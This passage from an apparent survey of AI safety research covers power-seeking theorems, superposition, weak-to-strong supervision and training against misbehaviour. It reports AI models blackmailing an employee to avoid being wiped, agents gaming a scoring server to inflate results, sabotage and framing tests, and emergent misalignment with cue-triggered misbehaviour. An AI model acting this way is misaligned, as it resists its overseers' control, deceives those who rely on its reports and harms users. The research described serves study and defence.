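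A reader asked about training systems on the outcomes of their actions for a very long time, until they pursue goals in many different circumstances. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, because "You train for agency, you might well get agency". The exception is large because training on outcomes, as with the theorem provers described earlier, has become a standard way to improve language models. His retraction therefore concerns what the theorems show, and doesn't establish that trained systems won't seek power.

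In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects to a different step. He distinguishes between what would help an agent reach its goals and what the agent will do. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that agents would seek power to an extreme degree, however much that harmed people. A preference for keeping options open is much weaker than that, and removing people might even close off some options.

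Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how we describe shutdown. Suppose we replace Off with Dreamland, a set of 98 connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things like counting sheep. With A and B, the agent now has 100 places to end up, and the best one is in Dreamland in 98% of cases. If we accept this result, we can make agents safe by offering them a Dreamland. We could reply that a sensible agent would see the 98 states as much the same, but then we can no longer predict what agents will do by counting states.

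The theorem is still correct, and it gave researchers a definition of power that they can compute. It does not establish that trained systems will or won't seek power, because nobody has shown that training picks goals even roughly the way they are counted in the theorem.

### Several features in one neuron

The other toy model comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. A network computes with neurons, each of which outputs a number called its activation. Some neurons in image networks conveniently respond to one recognisable feature of the input, such as a floppy ear. This seems to be rare in large language models, where most neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things.

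One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. It gives each feature a direction, which is a particular pattern across many neurons. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. The patterns overlap, so each neuron is part of several.

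Researchers could not easily test this on a real network, because nobody knows the complete list of its features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, who worked mostly at Anthropic, therefore made up the features themselves. Each feature was a number that was zero most of the time and otherwise lay somewhere between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze a list x of n features into a shorter list h of m numbers and then recover the original:

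h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

W is a table of weights whose columns give each feature's direction, Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged, and b is a list of adjustments. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training changed W and b to make x′ as close to x as possible, with errors on more important features counting more.

The smallest case has two features and one number to store them in. The network can store the first feature and ignore the second, or it can store the difference, h = x₁ − x₂, and read the features off as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only the first feature is active, with value 0.8, the readings are 0.8 and 0. If only the second is active, with value 0.5, they are 0 and 0.5. The readings are correct in both cases. But if both features are active with those values, h is 0.3, and the readings are 0.3 and 0, which are both wrong.

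Whether storing the difference helps depends on how often the features are active together. Suppose they are equally important and each is active with probability p. Ignoring one and always guessing its average gives an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4. Storing the difference gives p²/3, which is smaller when p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1 it is about nine times smaller, while at p = 1 it is four times larger. Without the ReLU, a first feature of 0.8 would always produce a false reading of −0.8 for the second, and superposition would never be worthwhile.

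### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

Elhage and colleagues found the same sharp switch in larger networks. With two dimensions for five features of different importance, a network trained on always-active features gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the others. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

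In a regular pentagon, setting one feature to 1 produces false readings of 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and negative values in b reduce the positive ones.

With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the directions formed several shapes at once, each in its own dimensions. Some were opposite pairs, which use half a dimension per feature. Others were triangles (2/3), tetrahedra (3/4) and pentagons (2/5). Many of these shapes are also solutions to the Thomson problem, which is to find how points that repel each other settle on a sphere.

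These networks only stored features, so Elhage and colleagues also trained one to compute with them. Its 40 neurons had to find the absolute values of 100 features. The direct method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons would handle only 20 features. Each neuron served a single feature when features were often active, and many features when they were very rarely active. At frequencies in between, the network contained both kinds of neuron, and some neurons responded strongly to one feature and weakly to others. Researchers had already seen these patterns in real networks, so the result made superposition a more credible explanation for them.

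### Sparse autoencoders

Elhage and colleagues hoped to eventually list every feature in a model. With a complete list, researchers could check that a model has no mechanism for, say, deliberately deceiving people. They suggested three ways to deal with superposition: train models without it, find the feature directions in a trained model, or combine the two.

Most of the later work used sparse autoencoders to find directions in trained models. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Its training penalises reconstruction errors and the use of too many nonzero numbers. Researchers look at the texts that make a given number large and try to say what it represents. The toy network squeezes many features into a few dimensions, and the autoencoder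 tries to reverse this.

The toy model led to this method, which Anthropic applied to a small language model in 2023 and to one of its commercial models, Claude 3 Sonnet, in 2024. Many of the resulting directions had a recognisable meaning, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. As the toy model had suggested, directions can be easier to interpret than neurons, and looking for sparse combinations is a way to find them.

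Elhage and colleagues had also foreseen that nobody would know how many features to look for and that the computation would be enormous. They suspected that the neat shapes were partly specific to the toy model, because real features differ in importance and often occur together.

Recovered directions are also harder to check in a real language model. In the toy model, researchers can compare each one with the true direction, but in a language model the true directions are unknown. A direction may look meaningful and still miss many of the cases it seems to represent. A narrow feature may also activate in place of a broader one in some cases, so that the broader feature doesn't activate when it should.

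### Tests against simple probes

Since there is no answer key, researchers began to ask whether sparse autoencoders help with practical tasks. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Many of the requests contained jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards), and the test used jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

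The team compared the autoencoder's features with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's original activations, using weights learned from labelled examples. They expected a detector built on a few meaningful features to detect new jailbreaks better, because it should rely less on accidental patterns. Instead, the linear probe was almost perfect and the autoencoder's features did worse. They decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

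In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage in difficult conditions, such as scarce data, wrong labels and changes between training and test data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they report that promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong, simple method for comparison. They also note that newer autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately but are not correspondingly more useful.

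These tests count against the tool more than against the concept. A linear probe uses a single direction, so its success fits the assumption that features are directions. A probe also needs labelled examples of something researchers already know to look for, while Elhage and colleagues wanted to discover features nobody had thought of. Kantamneni and colleagues say they can't rule out other uses for the autoencoder. But the results count against using it for that original goal too. Both methods started from the same activations, so the autoencoder had probably lost or scattered some of the information about harmful intent. With such gaps in its list of features, researchers can't conclude that a missing feature is absent from the model.

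### Google DeepMind's change of course

Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. It now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are tasks on existing models that stand in for the real goal. Nanda recommends trying simple methods first, such as probes or reading a model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only when those fail.

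Nanda had already given up hope of a complete account. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, he argued for combining partial insight with other safety techniques. The episode's summary describes detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time. That would help people find problems, but the concept they most need to know about could be among those missed.

Proxy tasks are also auxiliary problems, so each needs its own argument that progress on it will transfer to the real goal. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a response that mostly supports the change, warns that the harder researchers work to improve a score on a proxy task, the more likely the task is to drift away from the goal. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that researchers will pursue scores at the expense of understanding. Its example is a type of tool that describes activations in words. Researchers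 can't trace which part of an activation produced the description, and the description may be invented.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* defended more open-ended research, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. This is a good reason not to require every project to have an application, but it doesn't help researchers choose between sparse autoencoders and other open-ended work. Proxy tasks revealed a weakness in sparse autoencoders that years of improving reconstruction had not.

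### The toy model in 2026

Researchers still use both the autoencoders and the toy model for narrower purposes. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to measure how much superposition a network contains, and checked the measure on the toy model, where the features are known. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) trained toy networks on 1,000 features that differed in frequency. The networks represented the more frequent features better, and they represented most features either almost fully or not at all.

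*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) makes all features equally important. It distinguishes partial representation, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions but drops some, from full representation, in which it stores them all. The distinction matters for anyone who wants a complete list of features, because no autoencoder can recover a dropped feature from the activations.

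## Weak models supervising strong ones as a stand-in for human oversight

AI systems may do work that people can't check, which makes human oversight difficult. In 2023 AI companies aligned their models mainly with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers serve as the reward. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, the raters may not be able to tell whether the code is safe to run or does what the user asked.

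Nobody could study this problem directly in 2023, because no model was broadly more capable than its supervisors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied an analogous problem instead, with a weak model in place of the human supervisor and a stronger model in place of the superhuman one. This setup keeps the gap in ability, but at a level where people know the right answers. The team hoped that a method developed on the analogous problem would carry over to the original, as in work on the Riemann hypothesis, where curves stood in for whole numbers.

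### One model teaches another

The experiment needs a task with known answers, such as deciding whether somebody has answered a science question correctly. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model, the teacher, on correct answers, and let it label a fresh set of examples. Some of its labels are wrong.
2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its performance is the ceiling, an estimate of the best the student could do.

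The student might simply learn to reproduce the teacher's labels, mistakes included, since that is what it is trained to do. But a large model has already learned a great deal from its original training text, so the labels may only need to indicate which task it should perform. Burns and colleagues call it weak-to-strong generalization when the student outperforms its teacher. They measure it by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

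PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 12/20 = 0.6. The PGR is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have after learning from correct answers.

### Results on three kinds of task

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, with the largest taking about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. The student outperformed its teacher in nearly every pairing, but the gain varied by task.

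The method worked best on 22 sets of two-choice language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense. The PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students.

In chess puzzles, where the student had to find the best first move, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers and could exceed 0.4 when the teacher was not much smaller than the student. Results on the puzzles improved when training went through a series of models, each teaching the next larger one. This method brought little improvement on the language questions and none on the third task.

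That task was to train a reward model, which predicts which of two replies a person would prefer. Companies use such predictions to train chatbots, so this task is the closest of the three to real oversight. It also gave the worst results, with a PGR that was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. Training the student beforehand on the text of the replies, without the preferences, raised the PGR by 0.1 to 0.2.

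Students that trained for too long began to copy their teachers' mistakes. When a student was much more capable than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping training at the peak would have helped, but finding the peak requires correct answers, which a human supervising a superhuman model would not have.

To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues changed what the student learns from. They mixed the teacher's label with the student's own current answer, rounded to yes or no. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student leans towards yes. With a weight of 0.75 on the student's answer, which they used for the largest students, the new target is

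0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825,

so a confident student can overrule its teacher. On the language questions, with the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. But the rounding was set so that half of the answers in each batch came out as yes, which suited these questions because Burns and colleagues had balanced them. A supervisor looking for rare cases of malicious code would not know what share to expect.

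### Two differences from the real problem

Burns and colleagues named two ways in which their experiment might be easier than the original problem, and ran a small test of each.

The first difference is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, because they learn from human text, and may therefore reproduce human mistakes. The students in the experiment had no comparable practice at predicting small models. Larger students also copied their teachers' mistakes less than smaller ones did.

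Burns and colleagues tested what happens when copying is easy by adding the teacher's verdict to every question, as either "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect". The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the student's own answers mixed in, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046. This is an extreme case, since real questions will not come with the supervisor's opinion attached, but it shows that the good results depended on the teacher being hard for the student to imitate.

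Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same error rate and got very different results from them, because the kind of mistake matters as well as the number. If 30% of the labels are wrong at random, the correct answer is still the best guess for every question, and a student with enough data can learn to ignore the errors. But if the labels are wrong on all the longest questions, the student can learn that pattern instead. Human mistakes are seldom random, so errors that are easy to learn are the more worrying comparison for human oversight.

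The second difference is that the students' training text, which people wrote, probably included similar tasks. A superhuman model's most important knowledge may never have appeared in any text and may be harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues tested this with photographs. The teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were two versions of DINO, a network that learns from images without labels, so its training included no examples of the task.

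| Student | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

Both students clearly outperformed AlexNet, so a student can outperform its supervisor without having seen the task before. However, people sort photographs well, so the test provides little evidence about knowledge that no person has. In the table, the ViT-B/8 student gained more accuracy than the other student but has a lower PGR because its ceiling is much higher.

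### What later studies confirmed and changed

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, replicated the basic effect with openly available models, finding a positive PGR on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. But most of its attempts to increase the effect failed. Mixing in the student's own answers helped on 16 of the 21 datasets, which is only weak evidence of a general benefit. This is compatible with the results of Burns and colleagues, who saw large gains from that method only when the student was far larger than its teacher.

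Burns and colleagues thought the teacher drew out what the student already knew. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks and found that students also learn new things from their teachers. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, passing the teachers' 79.2%. Students trained on correct answers instead reached 86.3%, so the PGR was about 0.46.

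But a student could in principle score above the ceiling, because the teachers were right on some questions that the ceiling models got wrong. A student that perfectly combined its teacher's knowledge with the ceiling model's would reach 89.2%, for a PGR of 1.4. Students gained most when they and their teachers made different mistakes. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 language models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which is a problem for any plan to have AI systems supervise each other.

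Mathematical studies of simplified models show that a student can outperform its weaker teacher but can also learn the teacher's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its teacher by at least the amount they disagree. It also finds that the teacher has to be fairly good and that too much training on its labels harms the student. In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a student trained on a limited number of examples either comes close to the best possible performance or gets worse by fitting the teacher's errors, depending on the conditions.

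Burns and colleagues suggested checking the analogy with real people as weak supervisors. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) did something like this on a task that language models perform far better than people. Five people labelled the examples and were right only 60% of the time on the test questions. Prompting a model with examples that had such labels did not bring out its full ability. This test was small and used prompts instead of fine-tuning, but it is closer to the original problem than an experiment in which one model supervises another.

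The same study describes a case where a method that uses no labels is bound to fail. Suppose the supervisor prefers poems that mention the sun. A model asked only which of two poems is better cannot discover this preference, however much it knows about poetry. Drawing out a model's knowledge works only if the model already has the concept the supervisor cares about and connects it with the task.

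### Nine copies of Claude

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on this auxiliary problem. They gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 their own workspaces, a shared forum, a store for code and a server that returned the PGR of any method the agents submitted. The agents had to find a better way for a model with half a billion parameters to teach one with four billion to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. This task is much like the reward-model task on which Burns and colleagues had done so badly.

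Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Starting each agent in a different, loosely described direction helped. Without this, they soon converged on similar ideas. In that case they reached only about three times the human score, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

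People could still understand the methods the agents found. One, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the teacher's label as a piece of evidence and combines it with the student's own opinion by Bayes' rule. Suppose the teacher judges 70% of similar pairs correctly and prefers reply A, while the untrained student gives A only a 20% chance of being better. The odds for A are then

(0.7/0.3) × (0.2/0.8) ≈ 0.58,

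which is a probability of about 37%. The student trains on this figure instead of the teacher's plain verdict for A. The full method estimates the teacher's reliability separately for each example, and updates everything twice as the student improves.

Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, finds a direction in the student's activations that separates the claims "A is better" and "B is better", without using labels. It then uses the teacher's labels to determine which end of the direction means "true", and trains the student mostly on examples where the direction and the teacher agree.

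### How much of the score was real

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On a set of mathematics questions, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. On coding questions, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing an answer and checking whether the score rose. On a test with 1,000 questions, each newly correct answer raises the accuracy by 0.1 percentage points.

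Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. A subtler problem is that the agents could submit as many methods as they liked and see the score each time. If someone trains 100 equally good versions of a model and keeps the one with the best test score, that score will overstate how good it is. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become part of the development process. Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against correct answers many times, but they kept their largest model and about half of the language datasets in reserve.

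The tests on new datasets are therefore better evidence than the 0.97. The researchers tried two of the agents' best methods on mathematics and coding, changing only the methods' settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on coding. It relied on the student's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code.

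Wen and colleagues then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems Anthropic uses to train its commercial models. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as the Bayesian one with a PGR of 0.78. A headline on the news site The Decoder said the results had vanished in production. That is an overstatement, because the report describes no such trial of the winning method. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to bring out Sonnet's own opinions because they only asked it to choose between A and B in a single step. They also think the agents' methods tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were developed on.

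*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to expect trouble outside the test. It examines several ways of getting true answers from a model without reliable labels, including the search for a direction that the 0.93 method starts with, and argues that the usual test data are too tidy. Adding a remark to mathematics problems that somebody agreed with one of the solutions lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. When the task was to judge whether political statements were true, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead. The paper did not test weak-to-strong methods, and the agents' method also uses the teacher's labels, which may protect it to some extent. But a weak teacher could easily share the same bias.

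### What a score near 1 would prove

A method that reached a PGR of 0.97 on many datasets and models, without gaming, would be a very good way for small models to teach larger ones. To conclude that it also lets people supervise superhuman systems, we have to assume that people's mistakes affect a student in much the same way as a small model's do. The experiment in which copying was easy gives a reason to doubt this assumption, because the PGR fell almost to zero even though the teacher's labels were exactly as accurate as before.

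In mathematics, an unproven analogy can be a harmless source of ideas. Alpöge and Claude could take theirs from finite fields because Lean then checked the proof about whole numbers directly. No such check exists for the original problem of humans overseeing stronger models. Nobody could calculate a PGR for it either, because the formula requires a ceiling model trained on correct answers.

Burns and colleagues wrote that, besides getting high scores, researchers would need to understand when and why a method works and make the experiments more like the real problem, for instance by having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest models. They did not expect this approach to align arbitrarily capable systems, so they planned to use it on the first model able to do alignment research, which might be only moderately superhuman, and have that model work on aligning the rest. The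 plan assumes, among other things, that a model has no hidden goals at the end of its initial training.

Anthropic likewise says that its result does not make Claude a general-purpose alignment scientist, because the researchers deliberately chose a problem with a single, objective score. It hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could train agents to judge vaguer questions, such as whether a research project is well designed. It also thinks the bottleneck in alignment research could shift from having ideas to evaluating them.

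Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think the plan could fail here. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they argue that researchers cannot measure how well training on an easy task carries over to a hard one if they cannot evaluate performance on the hard one. Their argument applies even to agents that are honestly trying to help. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Other sciences can correct an error after something goes wrong, but in alignment the first sign of an error might be a dangerous system already in use.

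More experiments of the same kind may not help much, because they may all rest on the same mistaken assumption. Suppose ten studies indicate that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on the same analogy, and the analogy has a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are misleading is still 20%.

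A higher PGR would not easily answer this objection. The objection applies directly to Anthropic's hope of using weak-to-strong methods to train better judges, since somebody would have to establish that the judges are right about questions people can't settle. Another approach is to split such questions into checkable parts, as in debate between two AI systems, though Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing versions can combine pieces of evidence that share errors.

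They also propose auxiliary problems that are closer to the original. In one, non-experts supervise an AI on specialist questions, and experts then check the outcome. In another, agents work on research questions that people have answered too recently for the answers to be in the agents' training data. The first uses real human judgement and the second uses real research, and both still provide a correct answer for comparison.

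Anthropic's next study with automated researchers, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), addressed problems that are easier to measure. Agents worked to reduce ten known faults in existing models, such as deception and flattery, for which public tests exist. Their best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The agents' methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In one trial, an agent trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples and came close to the released model's scores on these faults. Because the tests measure the faults directly, the trial did not have to rely on an analogy with weak teachers. Chen and colleagues caution that the result covers only those ten faults and does not directly apply to the model's overall alignment.

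## Training a model on narrow cases of good or bad behaviour

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so they train it on some and rely on what it learns to carry over to the rest. In Pólya's terms, they solve special cases and leave the generalization to the training process. Experiments since 2025 have found that some trained behaviours barely carry over to new situations, while others generalize much too broadly.

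### Teaching a model not to blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent with the goal of serving American interests handles a company's email. The agent reads that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it, and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the wipe.

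In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training this fault away. They used the blackmail test and two others, in which a model can sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Most of their experiments started from Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5, or from the underlying models before they became chatbots. The initial training of both ended before Anthropic published the scenarios, so it could not have included descriptions of them. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials, averaged over the three tests.

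The team first tried training on cases like the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, and they kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did nothing wrong. Training Sonnet 4 on these reduced the rate only to 15%.

Next the team changed the responses by giving the model extra instructions while it wrote them, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to leave final decisions to people. They deleted these instructions before training. The dilemmas were of the same kind and the model again did nothing wrong, but it now tended to explain its ethical reasons. Training on these responses reduced the rate to 3%.

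The most efficient training data looked quite unlike the test. It consisted of conversations in which a person has the dilemma and the model only gives advice. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defence should be allowed to affect without human approval. The model discusses what could go wrong and suggests a tiered system, but declines to name a figure because the people who run the grid should decide that.

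| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|
| No further training | 22% |
| Cases like the test, good actions only | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with ethical reasoning | 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice on other people's dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same, without the final rewriting | 19% |

The advice data had 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) and worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like cases. But the last row shows that changing who has the dilemma did little by itself. In the final step of preparing the data, Claude compared each piece of advice with the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and rewrote the advice to fit. Without that step, most of the benefit disappeared.

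Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour, and the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Training on cases like the test lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the test but did not improve the results of separate audits. Such training is risky because it removes a warning sign but leaves most of the problem. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not Claude Opus 4.5, on cases like the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

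### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to teach the constitution as a whole. They had Claude write blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about it, and added stories about AIs that behave well. They took a model that had not yet been made into a chatbot and trained it on this material, then on a small set of ordinary conversations. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not focus on blackmail and many were about situations as ordinary as a difficult conversation with a user. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, which average three tests on a finished model.

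The team thinks that where safety training has gaps, a model falls back on what it learned from its original training text, including science fiction in which AIs turn on people. In line with this, Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, at least in a model of Haiku's size. Adding variety to ordinary chat exercises by including descriptions of tools also made the test scores improve faster, even though the tools were of no use in those exercises.

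Documents can also affect what a model learns from narrow examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on documents describing different specifications of how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The two could end up with different values. This makes sense because a set of examples usually fits more than one rule. A model trained to refuse to forge records could learn honesty, or only caution about records.

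### Where the inventor's paradox stops applying

These results resemble the inventor's paradox, in which a more ambitious claim is easier to prove. Teaching a model to reason about ethics removed blackmail with much less data than teaching it to pass up opportunities for blackmail.

In mathematics, however, the stronger claim implies the weaker one. If a sum is at most 2 − 1/n, it must be less than 2. Nobody has proved that a model with a good character, by any available measure, will never blackmail anyone. After training on the constitution and the stories, the model still blackmailed someone in 19% of trials. Models that gave better answers to open-ended questions about their values also blackmailed less, but that is a correlation. The only argument that the training transfers comes from testing the model on situations left out of training, and the results don't guarantee how it will behave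 in situations that weren't tested.

The advice data are an example of analogy, because advising an engineer and deciding whether to blackmail one are different tasks with a similar structure. They are not a generalization, which would be a wider problem that includes the test. The constitution documents are closer to a true generalization, and they needed far more text. The most effective large set had over 300 million tokens, a hundred times as many as the advice data.

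### From insecure code to broad misbehaviour

Bad behaviour learned in a narrow setting can also spread to others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to programming, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

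Betley and colleagues used two control datasets, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). One had the same requests but answered them with secure code. The other had the same insecure answers, but the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither made the models misbehave broadly in the original tests. Since the same insecure code had different effects depending on the request, Betley and colleagues suggested that the spread of misbehaviour depends on whether the answer implies bad intentions.

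According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the original effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code lowered alignment scores in all four model families it tested, including the newer GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5.

Training on narrow data other than code can also cause broader misbehaviour. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. All eight sets produced more misbehaviour than insecure code did, while correct answers in the same fields produced none. A model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money when asked for ways to make money quickly. Wang and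 colleagues also cite another team's finding that models with as few as 14 billion parameters can give misaligned answers 40% of the time and remain coherent 99% of the time. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, got a similar effect by training models to stop refusing requests in a single area.

### A bad character

The loss of safety training can't fully explain why fine-tuning a model on wrong answers makes it misbehave. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and wrong answers made it misbehave about as much as the ordinary version.

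Their own explanation, now a leading one, is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the unpleasant ones. They used a sparse autoencoder, which finds meaningful directions in a model's activations, and tested the effect of each of the 1,000 directions, out of 2.1 million, that had grown most during fine-tuning. The direction with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the activations of the original GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misbehaviour. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the activations themselves. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models that had learned to give bad answers through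 reinforcement learning.

A model could in theory learn to write insecure code and otherwise stay the same. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for such a narrow solution by varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. None of the 29 schedules they tried, on one model and one subject, gave better broad behaviour while fitting the training examples equally well. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the model also became broadly misaligned, even though it received only a score for each wrong answer, which carries much less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues conclude that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

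Here the broader change seems easier for training to find, as in the inventor's paradox, though nobody wanted it. But 29 failures with one model don't rule out a narrow solution.

The idea of a character may also explain why Anthropic's first dataset had so little effect. A model that passes up a chance for sabotage could be honest, obedient or inattentive, so the example gives little evidence about which character to strengthen. Undisclosed security flaws and explicit ethical reasoning narrow the possibilities more, because fewer decent characters would write the flaws and fewer bad ones would reason that way. This is only a guess, because the experiments used different models and measured different things.

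### Misbehaviour that returns on cue

Early results suggested that this misalignment was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step. This reduced its misbehaviour to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, so the effects of training on a narrow case of good behaviour can also spread.

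Dubiński and colleagues found that repairs of this kind can leave some misbehaviour that the usual questions don't reveal. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained poison, while the rest were harmless and had no fish. When a user wrote "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", the model never gave a misaligned answer. When the user mentioned a fishing trip instead, it gave one 8.7% of the time.

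Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a similar result. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when the prompt also told it to format its answer as Python text, the rate was 25%, and 43% for GPT-4.1. Training on the insecure code first and then on 10,000 helpful conversations worked much better, but with the Python instruction, GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without it.

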